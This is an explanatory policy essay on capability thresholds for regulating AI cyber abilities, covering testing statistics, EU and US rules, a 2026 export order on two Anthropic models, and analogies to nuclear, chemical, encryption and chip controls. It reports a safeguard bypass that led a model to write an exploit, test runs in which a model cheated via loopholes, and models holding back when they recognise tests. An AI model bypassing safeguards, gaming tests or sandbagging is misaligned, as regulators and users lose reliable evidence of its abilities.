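Suppose a legislature worries about AI systems that break into computers. It has to name the harm precisely enough for somebody to test for it, since "advanced cyber capabilities" could mean anything from explaining an old bug to taking over a power grid. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more specific. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

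Testers then need tasks that stand in for the harm, because they can't let a model attack a working power grid. They might put 30 programs with known flaws on an isolated network and count how many the model can take over. This count will overstate the model's ability if the model read about the flaws in training, and may understate it if the model gets two hours per program when an attacker could spend two months.

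The next step, elicitation, is to draw out the model's full ability. Tools and fine-tuning can determine the result, as they did when the bank's base model repaired 20 faults alone and the complete assistant repaired 70. Testers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. If the danger is that someone will steal or download the weights, testers should test the model without its refusals, because anyone who has the weights can remove them. If customers can reach the model only through its developer's servers, most attackers would face the safeguarded version.

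The score can be compared with a threshold only after that. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent and the bank's assistant takes over 14 of the 30 programs, or 47 percent. With so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 30 to 64 percent, so the assistant's true success rate could easily be above 50. The law therefore has to specify who has the burden of proof. With this result, the software firm has no duties if the regulator must show that the assistant is above the threshold, and all of them if the firm must show that it is below.

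### Thresholds that developers set

AI companies have used capability thresholds for longer than governments have. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stronger controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model two days later, limiting its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

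OpenAI therefore acted more than three weeks before it was sure. That is the cautious way to run a capability threshold, and in this case the company lost time on its most valuable product. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, chose the tests, ran them and decided what should follow. A less scrupulous company, or one with a closer competitor, could make each of those choices differently, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

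California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state doesn't set the thresholds, and whether a developer must have them still depends on training compute and revenue.

### Designation in the European Union

The EU AI Act allows capability to trigger duties directly. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission can therefore designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

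Those criteria mix ability with scale and reach. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data set, training compute, input and output types, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A mediocre but popular model could therefore meet a criterion unrelated to dangerous skill. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

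The Commission does not appear to have announced the designation of any model below the 10^25 line. Its power to fine providers is still new, and fewer leading models fall below 10^25 than below the American figure. The power to designate could still matter for distilled models, whose training compute understates their ability. It adds nothing for the bank's base model, which is already over 10^25.

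### Executive Order 14409

The United States has a federal capability threshold, but only the government and perhaps a few companies know where it is. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for codes and signals, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

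The benchmarks cover only cyber abilities, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen. Training compute is not a stated criterion. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. If so, capability may not be the only criterion, because a cheap or foreign model could have the same cyber abilities.

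Designation leads to a voluntary process. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies, give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with them to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit. Designation can also widen access, since the order directs officials to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate.

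A developer that declines to take part can still be assessed. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA might not tell developers the results, because the order requires sharing only "as appropriate". The order contains no appeal against a designation, no schedule for reviewing the threshold, and no rights that a company could enforce in court. The agencies must "maintain" the benchmarks, which implies some updating, but the NSA could leave the threshold unchanged for years or change it overnight without telling anyone.

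The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The White House said in August that the framework was complete. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the framework is unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The administration still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

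### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the president signed an order ruling out mandatory licences under its terms, the Commerce Department imposed one by other means. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to partners who use it to defend computer systems.

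| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone. |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sues the government. |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls. |
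| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately notifies one company that its exports need a licence. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion. The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for Americans too.

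Commerce relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The reasons quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, include no test score or threshold, only the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

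Mayer Brown found both grounds novel as Commerce applied them. The department had never treated access to a model over the internet as an export, and three of its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, indicate that it is not one. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the letter applied to every country. The lawyers accepted, however, that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the fear some basis in fact.

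A report by Amazon researchers led to the letter. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many of them found the same flaws and that all of them could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted its product back on sale, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If it is right, the Amazon report did not show Fable 5 giving attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere.

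Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that allowing a recall over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards can be bypassed in narrow ways. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

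The government's case is stronger than the Amazon report alone suggests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. It also expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. On this view, a small bypass is a warning about the safeguards, and the underlying capability is not in dispute. But the evidence then concerns the safeguards, and a rule based on it would need a measure of how well safeguards work, which the two sides had not agreed on beforehand.

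At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that the government had based the letter on its own evaluation of the risk. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, carries out such assessments, and that is-informed letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments. The administration says that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Such letters have the advantage of speed, since a department that had to propose a rule and wait for comments could not have stopped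 access the same evening.

Members of Congress from both parties were unconvinced. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies, and Pramila Jayapal called the enforcement ad hoc. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether Congress should pay for more enforcement before it had examined the bureau's policies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The letter was so broad that it also hurt the people it was meant to protect, because partners who used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to the model for two weeks.

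Anthropic got the models back by changing the safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says that the Center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with a shutdown over the old ones. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

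No judge has ruled on whether Commerce had the power to act, because Legion dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In the letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms "should circumstances change". Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. That gives companies a strong reason to join a voluntary scheme, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI had already shown its GPT-5.6 models to the government that month and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners.

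Two proposals would make a repeat less arbitrary. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce publish a control in its holding category for new technologies, with technical parameters that all developers could read. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for jailbreaks with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same. A regulator could at least use such a scale to judge when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, though the companies drafting it will also be subject to it.

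### When the test itself is wrong

A published threshold would not have settled the argument over Fable 5 if the tests behind it were unreliable, and some of the best-known tests are less reliable than their scores suggest. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

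The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest. If a law covered every model with a horizon of 40 hours or more, about a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under one scoring method and well above it under the others. None of the methods is plainly wrong. Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success is generous, because the run does not show that the model can do the task. But if the model cheated by finding a loophole in the test software, counting the run as a failure hides a skill that would matter to a regulator worried about break-ins. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long.

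Errors in a test's answers can also put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of them. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the problems on a 100-problem test with the same error rate. In the worst case, all 42 errors are wrong answers in the key, so the model gets credit for only 60 percent of the other 58 problems, about 35, and falls below a 50 percent threshold it should have passed. Errors are probably harder to find in tests of whether a model could help someone plan an attack, because those tests usually depend on human graders, while a computer can check the answers to Epoch's problems.

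Tests also become less informative as models improve. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on the corrected set, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model is above a fixed threshold, but not how far above. It can't rank leading models against each other, which a relative standard like Europe's "most advanced" models requires. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score doesn't always mean low ability.

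### How many tasks are enough

Even a flawless test gives a noisy score if it is short. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the typical error in the score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model's true success rate is 55 percent, the standard error of its measured rate is about 9 points on a 30-task test and 3.5 points on a 200-task test. The true rate is only 5 points above a 50 percent threshold, so on the shorter test chance alone can put the measured rate below it.

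| True success rate | Mistake | 30 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Scores below the 50% line | 23% | 7% |
| 45% | Reaches the 50% line | 36% | 9% |

The second row has higher figures because a model that solves exactly half the tasks counts as reaching the line. To cut the 7 percent in the top row to 1 percent, testers would need a little over 500 tasks. That is a lot when each task is a realistic break-in that experts have to build and check by hand.

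The table's figures also hold only if the tasks are independent, and they seldom are. Suppose the 200 tasks come in 20 families of 10, such as ten versions of one kind of password flaw, and a model that solves one task in a family is more likely to solve the others. With a modest correlation of 0.2 within each family, the test provides about as much information as 71 independent tasks, and the chance of missing the 55 percent model rises from 7 percent to nearly 20 percent.

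Retakes make the problem worse. If a developer may take three fresh 30-task tests and submit the lowest score, a model with a true rate of 55 percent will score under the line at least once more than half the time. Even an honest developer could benefit by repeating any test that gave a surprising result and stopping once the result looked reasonable. A law should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance or require developers to report all of them.

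A regulator can reduce the more serious error by acting on a score lower than the danger level. Suppose it worries about models with a true rate above 50 percent but starts an inquiry whenever a model scores at least 40 percent on 30 tasks. It now misses a model with a true rate of 55 percent only about 3 percent of the time, but it will examine a model with a true rate of 45 percent in 77 percent of cases, and one with a true rate of 30 percent in 16 percent of cases. Those false alarms are reasonable if they lead only to further tests, but not if they lead to lasting obligations. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard works in much the same way, because the company applied stronger controls to Astra on weaker evidence than it required for confirmation.

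### Secret tests and published ones

Developers normally train a model to do well on tests, but under a capability threshold they have a reason to want a low score. A developer that could see the tasks might train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving the underlying skill intact. Keeping the tasks secret makes this much harder. It also avoids giving attackers a list of the techniques the government considers most dangerous, which is the obvious reason for classifying the benchmarks under Executive Order 14409. Semafor's columnist, who dislikes the secrecy, thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what new models can do, and that officials would want to keep this private anyway.

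Keeping tests secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Epoch keeps most FrontierMath problems private to stop developers training on them, and that may be one reason so many errors lasted until 2026. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot examine the tasks, the scoring or the number of attempts, and may not even learn the result. Secret tests can also still leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of sensitive model details would attract malicious actors, and a store of test tasks would too.

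*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the government should publish the level of automated cyber ability that triggers a review but keep the test tasks secret. Export rules have long set public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, such as key length and processor speed, while agencies kept their own methods of assessment classified. The comparison is only partly apt, because a manufacturer knows the key length of its own product, but a developer that can't see the test doesn't know whether its model reaches a threshold of 50 percent. De Mooy also suggests a public screening measure, which would help more. The government could release a practice test of similar tasks, replace it as developers learn it, and publish the secret test's number of tasks, elicitation rules and estimated error rate, and none of this would help an attacker much.

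It would also help if an independent expert with a security clearance reviewed disputed results and reported only whether they stand, and if the NSA published old tasks once they no longer matter. The executive order mentions neither step.

### A noisy test against a precise proxy

Training compute, which a developer can estimate and an auditor can check, has none of these problems. But a compute rule can also misclassify models, mostly because compute has become a less reliable indicator of danger as capable models fall below the legal thresholds. Measuring compute more precisely does not fix this, so a 23 percent error rate is not enough on its own to keep a capability test out of a statute.

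In an invented population of 100 new models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are harmless. The dangerous models have a true success rate of 55 percent on break-in tasks, and the harmless ones have a rate of 30 percent. A compute threshold catches 12 of the dangerous models and misses the 8 whose developers used too little compute to reach it. It also catches 16 large but harmless models.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed (of 20) | Harmless models caught (of 80) |
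|---|---|---|
| Compute line, measured perfectly | 8 | 16 |
| 30 tasks, act at 40% | Fewer than 1 | About 13 |
| 200 tasks, act at 40% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 30 tasks, act at 40%, weak elicitation | 13 | About 13 |
| 200 tasks, act at 40%, weak elicitation | 18 | Almost none |

The short, noisy test makes fewer errors of both kinds than the perfectly measured compute proxy, and a longer test makes almost none. The compute figures are made up, so the table can't show how large the advantage would be in practice. It does show that the test's errors shrink with more tasks, because luck averages out, whereas a dangerous model trained with little compute stays below the compute threshold however often anyone counts its operations.

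The last two rows show that the case for testing could collapse if the tests understate what models can do. If the testers give the dangerous models poor tools, or the models hold back, so that they succeed on only 35 percent of the tasks instead of 55, the 30-task test misses 13 of these models, more than the compute line does. The 200-task test misses 18, because it measures the understated success rate more accurately. A legislature that wants to rely on tested capability should therefore improve elicitation before it lengthens the tests. The testers should gain nothing from a low score, and they should have access to the model without its safeguards and enough time to build a good harness for it.

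## Why does classification that works for physical goods fail for capability?

Unlike the weight of a piece of plutonium, an AI model's score on a hacking test depends on the tasks, the tools and how hard the testers try. Two arms-control systems have built workable rules on weights, and many proposals for governing AI borrow from those systems. It helps to know how they work before asking how much of them applies to models.

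### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants to check that countries are not moving civilian material into weapons. Its basic measure is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The agency's 2022 glossary sets this at 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235. Below that level, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are larger than the smallest masses that can explode.

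The form of nuclear material determines how quickly inspectors need to notice a loss. The IAEA estimates that a country would need 7 to 10 days to make finished bomb components from plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months from plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

Plants keep accounts of their material much as a shop keeps accounts of its stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

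Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts with 50 kg, adds 200 kg, ships out 190 kg and then measures 57 kg on site. It should have 60 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for. The shortfall alone doesn't show theft, because every measurement has some error. The glossary gives a typical error of about 1 percent for this kind of plant, or 2 kg on the 200 kg handled. If inspectors investigate any shortfall above 3.3 kg, they will raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time and detect a loss of 8 kg about 99 percent of the time.

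The method is less reliable at bigger plants. At a plant that handles 800 kg between stocktakes, the typical error is 8 kg, and a test with the same rate of false alarms would detect a loss of 8 kg about 26 percent of the time. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. More frequent stocktakes help, as does adding up results over time. Four consecutive shortfalls of 3 kg total 12 kg, whereas random errors would typically total only 4 kg.

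Inspectors can check the plant's measurements for themselves. The operator's measurements must meet international standards, and the IAEA can take samples for its own analysis or ask the operator to measure a reference sample whose contents the agency already knows.

### Listing chemicals and judging purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must cover poisons that are also industrial raw materials. It puts the chemicals that inspectors should watch on three lists, called schedules, which reflect both how dangerous a chemical is and how much industry needs it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

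| Schedule | Examples | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Inspection above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 tonnes |

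Inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, although the ratio for Schedule 3 is nearer seven. Plants therefore have to report at quantities well below those that can lead to an inspection, and inspectors can spend their time on the larger sites. Mixtures containing only a little of a Schedule 3 chemical generally need no declaration unless someone could easily extract a worrying amount.

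The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules only tell inspectors where to look. The Convention's annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", and Article II supplies the definition. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* calls this the "general purpose criterion". The Convention needs it to cover chemicals such as chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War but which isn't on any schedule because industry uses it in so many products.

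The criterion also covers poisons that nobody has listed yet. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that was not on any schedule at the time. It still counted as a chemical weapon because of its intended use. The countries in the Convention later added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Even without objections, the procedure can take about a year: 90 days for the executive council to make a recommendation, 90 days for countries to object and 180 days before the change takes effect.

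Tests based on a system's role in a decision resemble the chemical rule about purpose. But the chemical rule relies on quantity as evidence of intent, and the number of copies of an AI model doesn't provide that evidence. A water company may need 50 tonnes of chlorine, while a militia with no waterworks does not. A bank that repairs its own code and a gang that breaks into banks each need only one copy of a model, so an inspector who found the bank's base model on the gang's computers could learn nothing about its purpose from the amount.

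### Five conditions for a quantity threshold

A threshold based on quantity works well when five conditions hold. An instrument gives everyone the same reading. The amount is conserved, so a loss shows up in the accounts. Danger increases with quantity in a known way. A copy takes as many resources to make as the original. The item's significance depends on what it is, not on how somebody uses it.

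Plutonium meets all five, apart from small and predictable losses through radioactive decay. Nuclear safeguards also have a formula that combines quality and quantity. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the IAEA counts "effective kilograms", the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. On this measure, 100 kg of uranium is 0.16 effective kilograms at 4 percent enrichment and 81 at 90 percent.

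| Condition | Plutonium | Training compute | Model weights | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading for everyone | Yes | Roughly, from the developer's records | Yes for file size, which says little about danger | No, it varies with tasks and effort |
| Losses show | Yes | No, finished operations leave nothing to recount | No, theft leaves the original in place | No |
| More means more danger | Yes | On average, among models trained with similar methods | Weakly | Yes, if the test matches the harm |
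| A copy costs as much as the original | Yes | Yes for an identical run, but a similar model gets cheaper to train each year | No | No, a copied model has the same skills |
| Significance lies in the item | Largely | No, the same total can train a weather model | No, fine-tuning and harness change it | Partly, since one skill serves repair and attack |

Classification designed for physical goods works worst for model weights. The bank's base model has 400 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up 800 gigabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive and crosses a 10-gigabit connection in about 11 minutes, though the chip time to train the model cost about $56 million. A thief could copy the file and leave the original in place, so a stocktake would show nothing missing. Copying weights costs so little that the export rule based on a part's share of a product's value also produced contradictory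 results for them.

Compute is a better basis for classification than capability, but it is harder to verify than a quantity of plutonium. If inspectors doubt a plant's figures, they can weigh the plutonium again. Once a training run is over, they have only the developer's records, the bills and the model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures from companies, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

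Tested capability is more closely tied to the danger than compute is, but it is harder to measure, and copying the model copies the capability too. No single measure in the table has all the properties that let a nuclear inspector rely on one number.

### Computers that became ordinary

Export officials have tried three times to classify computing with rules like those for physical goods, and each attempt ran into a different problem.

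From the cold war onwards, the United States restricted exports of fast computers because weapons designers and codebreakers used them. By the 1990s the government rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of operations a second. In 1996 an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer rated above 7,000 to a civilian buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Apple later advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so fast that the government classed it as a supercomputer. By 2002 the government had raised the limit from 7,000 to 190,000.

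Congress's auditors concluded in 2000 that the measure was out of date. Buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster, so a limit on one machine said little about how much computing a buyer could assemble. In 2006 the United States replaced the metric with "adjusted peak performance", which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on. It counts only operations on 64-bit numbers and weights them by type of processor:

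adjusted peak performance = sum over processors of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. By 2018 it was 29 trillion, almost 40 times as high.

Even the better 2006 metric, which counts 64-bit operations, measured the wrong kind of arithmetic for AI. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers developers commonly use to train models, but only about 3.4 × 10^13 on 64-bit numbers. The metric therefore counts about 3 percent of the speed that matters for training. The proxy became outdated twice, once because ordinary machines became fast and once because the important work moved to a different kind of arithmetic. Both problems can also affect a fixed FLOP threshold.

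### Encryption, a function found everywhere

Until 1996, officials treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the usual limit for ordinary exports was a 40-bit key. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys a codebreaker has to try, so going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the work by 2^16, or 65,536. Key length is a better measure than training compute in two respects: it is easy to check, and it has an exact relation to the difficulty of guessing the key.

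The limit on key length had two weaknesses. A key short enough for American intelligence to break was also short enough for others to break. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. The limit also held back a feature that buyers could easily get elsewhere, since longer keys cost a software company almost nothing. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book, because the control did not cover printed books. Anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

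Meanwhile, browsers, phones and cash machines came to need strong encryption. In 2000 the United States allowed companies to export consumer products with keys of any length after a one-time review. In 2010 it exempted most products that contain encryption but are not primarily for security, computing or communications. The rules still include the 56-bit threshold, but they now have a long list of exceptions to it.

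The same approach would not suit the bank's assistant, because its skill with code works just as well against other companies' software. A cash machine's encryption protects its own messages and is of little use for anything else, so exempting the machine made sense. An exemption modelled on the one for encryption might also cover the assistant, since its primary function is arguably lending.

### A definition that caught the defenders

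In December 2013, the Wassenaar countries instead defined a type of software by what it does. Companies in Europe had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The new controls concerned "intrusion software", which avoids detection or defeats protections on a computer and then takes or changes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They covered the systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself.

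Security researchers saw that this described much of their own work. They often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and they explain the flaw to the software's maker, who may be in another country, to get it fixed. When BIS, the American export bureau, proposed its rules in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. That year HP withdrew because of the legal uncertainty from a hacking contest in Japan that awarded prizes for finding flaws.

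BIS renegotiated with the other countries, and in 2017 they agreed to exclude vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. BIS issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception meant to exempt most defensive work.

The definition described a function that attackers and defenders both use, a deeper problem than the drafting that critics blamed. The bank's assistant might write an exploit to check that its repair had worked, and a burglar's assistant would write the same exploit to get in. Commerce's letter on Anthropic's models hurt defenders in the same way.

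A threshold based on tested capability would have the same difficulty. Any model that is good at defending software will also score high on a test of writing exploits, so the duties the threshold triggers should not assume that the user is an attacker. Requiring that the weights be secured and incidents reported does defenders little harm, but requiring a licence for each foreign user could stop their work.

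### How arbitrary the nuclear numbers are

The failure of classification for capability makes the nuclear system look more scientific than it is. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium in its own accounting, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that member states treat any change to the IAEA's figure as a political question, because adopting 4 kg would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often and the agency is already short of money.

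NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the IAEA's figures for weapons-usable material are not technically defensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight, to about 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of uranium-235.

A threshold can be useful even if experts dispute it, and being round numbers chosen by committees is not reason enough to reject 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Whether a given amount means the same thing over time matters more. The IAEA's figures for uranium date from 1980, and 25 kg of uranium-235 can make a bomb today just as it could then. Better designs need less material, which is part of the case for lower figures, but physics limits how far the amount can fall. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how little compute it could take to train a model that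 breaks into computers.

### Counting chips instead of models

Chips are physical goods and meet the conditions better than compute totals do. A manufacturer knows a chip's speed and can give each one a serial number. A stolen chip is missing from the rack, and a second chip costs about as much as the first. More chips provide more computing power. Chips fail only the last condition, because a data centre can use the same ones to train a language model, forecast the weather or render a film.

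Large training runs are hard to hide, and Ansari points out another advantage, that governments can deny buyers access to advanced chips. The industry is also concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each type of sensitive equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59.

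American export rules therefore define restricted chips by performance. Since October 2023 the main measure has been "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so that a chip gets no advantage from using shorter ones:

total processing performance ≈ trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H100's total processing performance is about 989 teraflops × 16 bits, or 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise use many small chips in place of a large one.

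These rules have followed a similar course to the older computer controls, but faster. The first version, in October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. After the government rewrote the rule in 2023, Nvidia produced the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the licensing threshold of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The H20 was slow at training, but its large, fast memory suited it to running trained models. In April 2025 the government issued a letter requiring a licence for it anyway.

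A product designed to stay under a limit exploits a loophole only if the limit is in the wrong place. The H20 chip was a problem because the government cared about running models as well as training them, and the rule measured mainly arithmetic speed. Chips are still easier to control than models, because regulators can correct a misjudged limit for the next shipment, but nobody can recall published weights.

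Chip counts are also a poor guide to finished models. Training the bank's base model took 58 days on 20,000 chips. Running it requires enough memory to hold 800 gigabytes of weights. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so ten would just hold the weights, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each would probably be enough to run the model. A regime that monitors sites with thousands of chips could detect the training run but miss a thief running the stolen model.

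### A nuclear agency for AI

Several proposals for international control combine chips, compute thresholds and an inspectorate. Belfield suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safeguards for large training runs and check that countries applied them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would let only countries that met those safeguards import the best chips, which would give countries a reason to join. The agreement would start with unique identifiers and a register of advanced chips, followed by random audits.

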